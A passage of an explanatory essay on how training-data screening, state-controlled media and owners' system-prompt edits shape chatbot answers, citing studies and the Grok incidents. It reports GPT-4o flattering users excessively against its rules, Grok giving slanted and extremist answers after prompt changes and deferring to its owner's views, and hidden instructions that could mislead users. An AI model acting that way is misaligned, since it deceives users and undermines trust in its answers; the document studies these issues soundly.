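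Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether this would work. Slocum and colleagues trained models on false documents, and the models mostly ignored both the credibility of the people named in the documents and notices calling the documents fake. But a model did learn to associate false claims with an instruction to pretend they were true. An address at the top of a web page seems more like those notices than that instruction, so developers would probably have to train the model specifically to use it.

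## Who selects the sources

The programs that could find the true answer even when most pages were false relied on a person to identify trustworthy sources or check a few answers. For a commercial chatbot, several groups rather than one person screen the text its answers draw on, and most of them screen for something other than truth.

| Who screens | What they decide | By what standard | Who can see the decision | Who can contest it |
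|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers | Whether crawlers may copy their site | Mostly copyright and payment | Anyone | Nobody, though a developer can offer to pay |
| Crawl operators | How many pages to take from each domain | Links from other domains, for Common Crawl | Anyone, if they publish the archive | Site owners can leave, but can't appeal a low rank |
| Filter designers | Which pages to drop or repeat | Resemblance to chosen examples, and blocklists | Usually only the developer | Nobody outside |
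| Companies that license news | Which outlets to pay | Commercial value | The public learns of the deal but few of its terms | Publishers, in negotiation or in court |
| Wikipedia's editors | What articles say and which sources they cite | Published rules | Anyone | Almost anyone |
| Search engines | The order of results | Relevance and reputation, by a secret formula | Users see only the results | Site owners, after some penalties |
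| Rating firms | How reliable an outlet is | Published criteria | Customers, and partly the public | The outlet |
| Post-training raters | Which of a model's answers is better | The developer's instructions | Usually only the developer | Nobody outside |

### Publishers and crawlers

A website can use a public text file called robots.txt to list the crawlers it wants to keep out. Crawlers can ignore the file, although the major AI crawlers generally obey it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites, as classified by the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the entire site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023 the figures were 23% and 4.6%.

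By May 2025, about 48% of the reputable sites and 3% of the misinformation sites excluded Common Crawl's crawler. Misinformation sites made up 17% of the working sites in the study, but if the crawler obeys these exclusions, their share of the sites it can still copy rises to about 27%. This calculation counts sites, not pages, and the study's lists aren't a sample of the whole web, so it gives only a rough idea of how much blocking can increase the share of misinformation sites.

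Reputable and misinformation sites may differ less in what crawlers can collect than in what their robots.txt files disallow, because some sites block crawlers without naming them there. When the researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused them. The researchers didn't examine any training corpus, and a newspaper that blocks crawlers today may still be in one through older crawls, copies on other sites or a licence.

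Publishers probably block crawlers mainly to control or sell their work, so the loss of edited journalism is a side effect. Independent public broadcasters also supply a falling share of web crawls.

Outsiders can see what Common Crawl has collected, so DFRLab could count the Pravda network's articles in Common Crawl's archive. Nobody outside a company can do the same with that company's private crawl.

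### How a filter learns what good text is

OpenAI trained a filter to choose web pages for GPT-3, and Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. It works like this:

1. Somebody picks a collection of good text. In the rebuilt version, this was Wikipedia, a large set of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up.
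2. Somebody picks text to compare it with, in this case a random sample of Common Crawl.
3. A program gives a weight to each word or short phrase, positive if it helps to identify the good collection and negative if it points to the other.
4. For each new page, the program adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability that the page belongs with the good collection.

The rebuilt filter sorted new text into the right collection 91.7% of the time. Its training data did not label which pages were true. Its standard came partly from the votes of Reddit users, 71% of whom were male in 2016 and most of whom were under 30.

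Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas, scored higher on average, but each effect was small. Where local houses cost twice as much, a school's average score was one percentage point higher, and all the factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

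Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces written in the first or second person scored about 5 points lower. A resident's memoir of walking across the bridge when it opened in 1932 might well score lower than the town hall's formal notice giving the year as 1923.

The filter did not favour reliable news outlets over unreliable ones. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score about 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference between the two groups. The filter also scored fan fiction higher than Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays.

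Filters newer than the one for GPT-3 (2020) use different examples, which change whose writing they favour. *QuRating* (2024) found that selecting pages for writing style removes more text by people who call themselves hackers or YouTubers, while selecting for educational value removes more by DJs and drummers. *AboutMe* (2024) found that common programs that identify English text miss English pages from outside the English-speaking countries, especially from Asia. That step could remove a good local history of an Indian bridge before any quality filter scored it.

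Blocklists involve the same kind of choice. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that lists of forbidden words disproportionately remove text by and about minority groups.

A developer could leave out the quality filter. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that the makers of RefinedWeb, a large web corpus, did this and put more work into removing duplicates. The survey calls it an open question whether quality filters help. Without one, however, the largest share of the corpus comes from whoever publishes the most.

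### Political content in the training data

If filters favour certain writers, they might also tilt a corpus politically. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues took large samples from the training data of three families of open models and had language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral (*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, 2025).

| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left to right |
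|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Better and worse answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

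Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, though the vast majority were neither. Heavy filtering doesn't seem to be the cause, because RefinedWeb and the Pile, the least curated of the four pretraining corpora, have the highest ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. The corpora also leaned the same way on all eight policy issues the researchers examined, such as migration and the welfare state. Curation seems to have changed the strength of the lean on some issues, but not its direction. So the lean probably comes mostly from who writes on the web and what they write about.

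In a test on news articles, the labelling models correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance could be larger. Leaning left also doesn't make a document false, and the study didn't measure the documents' accuracy.

Ceron and colleagues then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Across the eight issues, a model's positions correlated with those in its training data at 0.88 on average. They point out that this doesn't prove the data caused the positions. The pretraining corpora also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model might match another model's corpus nearly as well as its own.

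### Licensed news and Wikipedia

Developers can buy some of the journalism that publishers have blocked. OpenAI has signed agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times and News Corp, among others, while the New York Times sued it in December 2023. The parties announce these deals but keep most of the terms private, so readers often can't tell whether the developer may train on the articles or only show them in search results. The money tends to go to publishers with large archives and good lawyers, and small local newspapers are unlikely to get an offer.

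Wikipedia's rules are public, and so are most of the arguments about how to apply them. Its verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check a claim against a reliable published source, which its guidelines describe as one with a reputation for accuracy and fact-checking. Its neutrality policy asks editors to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in such sources. Editors debate individual outlets and record the results in a list. In 2017, for example, they "deprecated" the Daily Mail, meaning editors should generally not cite it.

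Wikipedia editors may not add their own discoveries. An editor who saw the date 1932 on a bridge's parapet couldn't cite the visit and would need a book or newspaper that gave the date. If the only published history gave 1923, Wikipedia would probably give 1923 too. Because Wikipedia relies on published sources, it does little to fill data voids (topics on which little reliable information is available).

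Chatbots cite Wikipedia more than any other site, but most of their citations go elsewhere. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of AI search engines, found that Wikipedia received about 3.6% of all citations. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) gives 3.2% for ChatGPT. Wikipedia's share of training data is harder to establish. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) repeats an estimate of 3–5% for ChatGPT, but the share in Olmo 3's published mix is far smaller. These shares may understate Wikipedia's influence, because designers have also used it as an example of good text when training the filters that select data.

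People have disputed Wikipedia's neutrality for years. Gururangan and colleagues describe a persistent shortage of female and rural editors and a mainly Anglo-American perspective. Seven of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia are American presidents. Larry Sanger, one of its founders, argues that it leans left and that its list of sources shuts out conservative outlets. Elon Musk, who makes a similar complaint, launched a rival encyclopedia called Grokipedia. Editors have also deprecated The Grayzone, a left-wing site, which is evidence that the rules apply to both sides, but not that editors apply them equally strictly.

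Organised editing is a different problem, because a group can follow the procedures and still control the result. In August 2025 two Republicans in the US House of Representatives asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, for records about coordinated efforts to slant its articles. The clearest known case is Croatian Wikipedia. A 2021 assessment published by the foundation describes how a small group of administrators slanted articles there towards far-right nationalist history for about a decade and blocked editors who objected. The Croatian edition also had rules about neutrality and sources, but too few independent editors to enforce them.

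### Search engines, rating firms and raters

Chatbots from different companies select very different pages from their search results. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) ran 651 queries over three months and found that 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the websites of the brands concerned, compared with 17% of Gemini's. Someone who asks both chatbots about a product may get the manufacturer's account from ChatGPT and a reviewer's from Gemini.

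How well a text fits the question may matter more than the general quality of its site. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that fit was strongly associated with citation, while a commercial score of site quality ranked relatively low as a predictor. In *Synthetic Sources?*, government sites received a third of the citations to the 25 most cited domains, which included hardly any news outlets. A town hall's website that answers the exact question would do well on both counts, since it fits the question and is a government site.

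How often a chatbot cites sources does not show how accurate it is either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its responses and answered 85.0% of the questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and answered 93.7% correctly.

Rating firms assess outlets directly. NewsGuard gives news sites up to 100 points on nine criteria. Several concern things anyone can look up, such as whether a site names its owners and corrects its mistakes. The largest share, 22 points, is for not repeatedly publishing false or seriously misleading content, and someone has to decide what is false to award those points.

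Critics say these decisions are political. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, then a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of helping technology companies censor disfavoured views. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical, that it asks sites for comment before publishing criticism of them, and that many conservative outlets score well. Publishing the criteria makes particular ratings easier to dispute, but it can't rule out bias in which stories analysts choose to check. Gururangan and colleagues note that people are more inclined to trust news that fits their politics.

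Researchers depend on these firms too. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check's labels to decide which sites were reputable, and the reliability ratings in the test of GPT-3's filter came from the same organisation. If Media Bias/Fact Check systematically misjudges some kinds of outlet, that error affects both results. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the labels involve human judgement and mostly cover English-language sources.

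The raters used in post-training assess answers, not sources, but they can change which account a model gives. Developers write the raters' instructions and rarely publish them in full. Often the rater is now another model, following a prompt that someone at the company wrote. Olmo 3 is an exception to this secrecy. Its post-training data contained less political text than its pretraining data, but the selection was more lopsided. The example answers took a significantly stronger position than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues. The finished model still leaned the same way as before, so post-training mostly changed how strongly it leaned. This evidence comes from one family of models, and other companies may have made different choices.

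### A standard for the standard

All these people need a standard, and somebody has to judge whether it is any good. To test its criteria, a rating firm must check its scores against cases where it already knows which outlet was right. It knows that from other sources, whose reliability somebody also had to judge, and so on without end. Philosophers have discussed this regress since antiquity as the problem of the criterion. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, concludes that what counts as better training data is "a subjective question of values and norms". Gururangan and colleagues similarly argue that no single standard of quality suits every purpose.

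People can often test a screen without relying on it, for example by going to the bridge and reading the date on the parapet. A screen that keeps failing such tests is worse than one that passes them, whoever designed it.

Screens also don't have to be infallible if there are several of them, with published rules and a way to appeal. The town hall might get its page to the top of a search engine's results, but Wikipedia's editors could still reject the 1923 date. If they let it through, a historian with a newspaper from 1932 could reopen the question on the article's discussion page.

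This reply seems right but incomplete, because the screens are less independent than they look. Filter designers have treated Wikipedia and newspapers as models of good text, and Wikipedia's editors rely on newspapers to establish facts. A respected newspaper's mistake could therefore pass through all of them, just as eleven websites can repeat one source. The fairness of an appeal also depends on who hears it. On Croatian Wikipedia, appeals went to the administrators who had slanted the articles. For most commercial training data, outsiders can neither read the rules nor appeal to anyone.

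*Language Models* expresses the hope that developers will fit training data to different communities instead of looking for a universal standard. That could work for style, and perhaps for politics, but not for facts such as the year the bridge opened, which is the same for every community.

### What developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's July 2025 template, companies name the main datasets and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. For models on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

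Such a list could show whether a large propaganda site had supplied much of the scraped text. Forty websites with a page each about the bridge would probably be too small to appear on it. Developers also don't have to disclose in the summary which examples they used to train their quality filters. The Allen Institute goes much further by releasing Olmo 3's training data, which is why Ceron and colleagues could examine every stage of its training except the last, which is mostly mathematics and code.

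OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, makes objectivity the default and includes factual accuracy among the basic standards, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Under the Spec, models should describe the significant views on disputed subjects fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. The Spec doesn't list reliable sources, so the choice depends on what the model's training and search tools have led it to favour. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to *Model Release Notes* (2026). Leading questions with such premises caused many of the failures in audits of chatbots.

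Businesses that build chatbots on OpenAI's models can add private instructions. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) forbids a model from quietly following such an instruction in a way that misleads the user, unless the instruction is explicitly marked as confidential. A company might therefore be able to restrict its chatbot to sources it favours without users finding out.

A published rule also doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against their makers' specifications and reports significant gaps. One of its examples is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively, although OpenAI's rules forbade it.

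## How state-controlled media shifts what models say

A government can change a chatbot's answers indirectly, without approaching the company that built it or the people who select its sources. If officials decide what newspapers print and censors remove what they dislike, the text that crawlers collect in the country's language will favour the government. A model trained on that text will probably favour the government too.

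Governments can indirectly influence what models say without having AI in mind. Somebody may have built the Pravda network to feed language models, but governments controlled newspapers long before chatbots existed. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority, 2026), by the researchers behind the main study of the subject, reports no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past, but predicts that they will try in future.

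State-controlled media also differs from planted lies because much of its text may be true. In 2018 Russia opened a bridge to Crimea, the peninsula it had annexed from Ukraine four years earlier. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared how the two countries' state-controlled outlets covered the bridge in their own languages. Russian outlets reported construction milestones and economic benefits, while Ukrainian outlets reported damage to shipping and archaeological sites. All of these reports could be accurate, so a program that scores outlets by factual errors might rate both sides highly. But a model trained only on the Russian articles would learn a one-sided account of the bridge.

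### Official wording in training data

The most detailed evidence comes from six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*, a paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues that *Nature* published in May 2026. Five of the six concern China, where the researchers could trace some of the government's own wording. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both sets state-coordinated media.

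In the first study, they looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. They broke each document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared the sequences. If no sequence repeats within a document, the similarity of two documents is

shared sequences / √(sequences in one × sequences in the other)

and the researchers counted 0.2 or more as a match. A web page with 400 sequences and a news article with 100 would match if they had 40 in common. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a third text, and the other put it at 95%.

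About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Among those that mentioned football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Most of the matching pages share only some passages with a state-coordinated article. About 12% came from a known Chinese government or news site, though the researchers' list of sites was probably incomplete. They think the text more often comes from other people reusing standard official phrases across the Chinese internet. A developer who blocked every state outlet by its web address would therefore keep most of this text.

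Waight and colleagues also report that documents matching state-coordinated media outnumber those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. They identified Wikipedia documents by web address but state-coordinated media by wording, which also catches partial copies on other sites. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had learned the official phrases. The researchers picked the 1,000 twenty-word sequences that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each sequence and checked whether the model's ending nearly matched the original. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from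 the rest of the Chinese web.

This is good evidence that the models had seen the phrases in training, but weaker evidence that they had seen the articles, because official slogans also appear in speeches, school essays and foreign news reports. But the researchers also got models to reproduce some randomly chosen passages from scripted articles, which a model is less likely to have learned from other sources.

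### Adding scripted news to a model

Only the third study changed a model's training text and measured the result. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta whose original training text contained very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 documents of a single kind: scripted news, unscripted articles from the same controlled press on similar subjects and dates, or other Chinese web pages. They then trained every version on the same English examples so that it could answer questions.

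For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with that of a model that had received no extra Chinese text, and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text made no difference, GPT-4o would pick the new version's answer about half the time. After 6,400 scripted articles, it picked that answer nearly 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. All three kinds of text raised the rate, scripted news the most. The table summarises the answers to "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese, after 64,000 extra documents.

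| Extra training text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power |
| Other Chinese web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

Both sets of articles in the last two rows came from controlled newspapers and covered similar events, so the difference between the rows suggests that the government's own wording has an effect beyond that of the subject. The 80% figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers became, because a slightly warmer adjective counts the same as a reversal on whether China is a democracy.

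The experiment shows that scripted news caused the change in this model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1. The same articles probably have a smaller effect on a commercial model, which is trained on far more Chinese text of other kinds. Llama was also trained on the articles late in the process, and later text tends to have more influence.

The extra articles also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less so in Korean. The researchers attribute this to shared tokens, since those writing systems have characters in common with the simplified Chinese of the articles. The effect on English was weaker. If commercial models have learned from similar material, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

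### One question in two languages

To test this, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers into a single language and hid each answer's original language from the raters. The nine raters, all research assistants, picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. On questions that weren't about China, they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

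The team then used language models as judges, which allowed it to test more systems. The judges chose the Chinese answer in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Correcting these figures against a sample of human judgements changed them little.

A fifth study found the same pattern using questions about Xi or the Communist Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, rather than questions written by researchers. About half of the political requests in the ChatGPT sample asked for text for school essays or work tasks, so some of the official phrasing presumably ends up in documents that don't show its source.

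These two studies establish that changing the language of a question changes the answer. They don't establish that state media is the reason.

The models tested were old by the time the paper appeared, so the team repeated the test on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the companion website's *Model Audit* page, every model still answered more favourably in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. The old and new percentages aren't directly comparable, because this time the team left out any question that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions, which may well have been the most sensitive.

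A small gap between languages can also mean that a model favours the government in both. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, the Chinese answer won only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers already praised China's political system. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models in the same language, and ranks DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most favourable to China in both languages.

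### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, including Vietnam, Hungary and Finland, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. This ruled out countries like Spain, because most Spanish-language text comes from places the Spanish government doesn't control. The team asked about 134 questions per country, in both the national language and English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual score from Reporters Without Borders.

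The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer was the more favourable. For countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the national-language answer was slightly more critical. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the relationship also holds for newer models, again excluding refused questions. The share of questions refused ranged from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

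This result is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from other countries in wealth, type of government and how much people write online, and any of these could contribute to it.

### Other reasons for the gap

Models do not seem to be kinder about China in Chinese simply because they are more polite in that language. The human raters found no similar difference for other countries, and the model judges found no clear pattern for questions about Britain or the United States. Several models did describe Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but the Chinese press's coverage of friendly governments explains this more easily than politeness does.

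Translation could make an answer sound stiffer or warmer than the original, so the model judges compared each pair once in Chinese and once in English. Because each answer was translated for one of the two comparisons, a translation effect that was equally strong in both directions would cancel out.

English may also be an unusual baseline, since much English-language journalism criticises the governments in question. When the researchers used Spanish or Chinese as the baseline for the 37 countries, the results held, except for Claude Sonnet with the Chinese baseline. But the gap doesn't show which answer is more accurate, because the experiment would find the same gap if the English answers were unfairly harsh and the Chinese ones about right.

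Real differences of opinion are harder to rule out. Many people in China may approve of their government and say so online unprompted. National pride alone doesn't explain the pattern across the 37 countries well, because it should also produce flattering answers in the languages of countries with a free press. Llama's answers also moved further towards the government's position after training on scripted news than after training on ordinary Chinese web pages. But none of the studies measures how much of a commercial model's lean comes from official text and how much from sincere opinion. The two may not be fully separable, since people form their opinions partly from the news they are allowed to read and may keep critical views to themselves.

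Comparing answers in the two Chinese scripts may be only a partial way round this problem. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan, which has a much freer press, uses traditional ones. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares answers to the same questions in both scripts and in English. But scripted news in simplified characters also changed Llama's answers in traditional characters, so similar answers in the two scripts would not rule out an influence from mainland media.

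Post-training might also contribute. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, describes a separate test in which models refused more often to criticise governments that restrict speech. A model might also use the language of a question to predict what the user would like to hear. Researchers could check this by asking in English while claiming to live in Beijing.

Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six results has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best fits all six. That seems reasonable as a claim about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown. Their smaller study of official vaccination schedules suggests that public health authorities influence models in a similar way to state-controlled media, particularly in languages that few other countries use.

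A company could hide the gap by having its chatbot translate every question into English before answering. The researchers point out that this would remove a symptom of the institutional influence but not the influence itself. Users of every language would get whatever slant the English text has.

### Which state media remains in web crawls

State media are outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They include editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as controlled outlets such as RT. Li and colleagues measured how much state media reaches training data. They took a list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets' independence, and searched for their websites in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open corpora drawn from Common Crawl. Their dataset, released in October 2026, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries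 in 114 languages. Counting each web address only once leaves about 58 million.

In English crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. Multiplying the figures gives each group's share of all English pages:

| Outlets | 2013 | 2025 |
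|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The controlled outlets' share of English pages grew only a little, while the independent broadcasters almost disappeared. Li and colleagues identify two abrupt changes. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled. In 2024 the number of independent pages fell several-fold, while the number of controlled pages changed far less. They attribute the 2024 drop to publishers opting out of crawlers.

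Li and colleagues put state media at 0.2% of Chinese-language pages, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues matched to state media in CulturaX. The two studies used different corpora and different methods. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, which leaves out official wording reused on other sites.

In languages with little text online, a few outlets can supply a large part of it.

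| Language | Pages in the corpus | From state media | Controlled outlets' share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |

The Norwegian and Hausa rows show that a high share of state media needn't mean government control. In Uyghur, spoken mainly in western China, government-controlled outlets supply at least a tenth of all pages. The share could be higher, because the other Uyghur state media pages come from unrated outlets.

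Another limit is that Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled, so even Voice of America's articles from 2013 count as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share in English still rises from 33% to 82%. The label also doesn't identify which government controls an outlet. Radio Free Asia has long published in Uyghur and often criticises Beijing, so some of the Uyghur pages labelled controlled may be American.

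A rating of state control doesn't measure accuracy, and many of the articles have nothing to do with politics. The sample Li and colleagues print includes a Qatari newspaper's report on an English football draw and an Azerbaijani agency's article about honey.

### Searching one government's news

State media can also enter a model's answer through the articles it retrieves. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, asked in English and in the languages of the countries that claim them. The model had to choose which country a territory belonged to. The researchers' sample included about 216,000 English articles from Russian outlets and about 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. One Russian article said that Crimea had "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one said that Russia had "annexed" it.

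In one version of the test, the model retrieved only from the outlets of the country whose language the question used. A question in Russian brought up Russian state media, and one in Ukrainian brought up Ukrainian state media. The researchers measured how far the answers then diverged:

gap = (a − b) / b

Here a is how often answers in the language of the country that controls the territory agree with Wikipedia, and b is the same figure for answers in the other claimants' languages. If a is 80% and b is 40%, the gap is 100%.

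The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media the model had retrieved. The shift was largest when the articles were in English, the language governments use to address foreigners, and the gap exceeded 100% for two of the four models. Li and colleagues suggest that articles for foreign readers may be more polarising, or that a slanted view may influence models more when it is in English, but their experiment can't separate these explanations.

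Li and colleagues also checked how often the models' English answers agreed with Wikipedia. Retrieving state media lowered agreement in 8 of 16 set-ups, raised it in 2 and left it about the same in 6. Retrieving Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8 set-ups, as expected, since the answers were compared with Wikipedia. All four models date from 2024, and they have not yet repeated the test on newer ones. Ordinary chatbots rarely search only one government's outlets, but they could come close to doing so in a language where those outlets supply much of the text.

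In another version, the model retrieved from the state media of all the claimants. Its answers then varied less between languages, so people asking about Crimea in Russian and in Ukrainian would be more likely to get the same reply. But these mixed sources also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia.

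## How owners and governments steer a model directly

A town hall that owned a chatbot company could add one line to the chatbot's instructions saying that the bridge opened in 1923, instead of relying on forty websites. Most users would get that answer within minutes. A government that could give the company orders could do much the same.

Direct control means changing a model's answers by deciding how its developer builds or runs it. It has four main methods. The speeds in the table are rough.

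| Lever | What it changes | How fast it acts | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training text | What the model learns | Months, with the next model | Little, unless the developer releases the corpus |
| Post-training | Which answers and refusals the model favours | Days to weeks | Mostly just the answers |
| Standing instructions | What the model reads before every conversation | Minutes | The text, if the company publishes it or the model repeats it |
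| Lists of sites | Which pages the model may retrieve | Minutes to hours | Hints, from the sources that answers cite |

Developers call a model's standing instructions the system prompt. Editing it is the easiest way to steer a model, and the best-documented case of an owner doing this involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which answers users on his social network X.

### Grok's instructions

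In February 2025, Grok's system prompt briefly told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the prompt both times. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI then promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers 24 hours a day.

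Outsiders can measure the effect of a prompt change by asking a model the same questions under the old and new prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago research institute, using xAI's prompts from different dates. One question asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". In June, Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, which several studies support, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". By 6 July, xAI had told Grok to be "politically incorrect", and with that prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

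By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. It still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so a few lines of instruction did not override everything the model had learned. A version that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. If the reporters changed only the prompt between tests, the instructions alone caused the shift.

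Some of the instructions to Grok were about sources, including one to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased", which amounts to giving a whole class of publishers a low trust score. Fortune (2025) reports that around the same time, Grok cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, when it told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder links this to the instruction to be politically incorrect. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed a code update that brought back outdated instructions for 16 hours. The two accounts could describe the same fault. If xAI is right, someone who read only the published prompt would presumably have missed the fault, because other code added the outdated instructions.

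The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, documented that Musk's views can steer Grok 4 without any instruction to consult them. He asked the model whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". For another user, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran general searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

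The system prompt didn't tell Grok to consult Musk's views. Willison guessed that Grok used them as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave nearly the same explanation four days later. It added a line telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company also promised to fix the underlying model.

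If that explanation is right, an owner can influence a model without intending to, and publishing the prompt will not reveal the influence. Users found out only because Grok displayed its searches. A model that had learned Musk's opinions in training could have given the same answers without any searches for users to see.

### An encyclopedia under one owner

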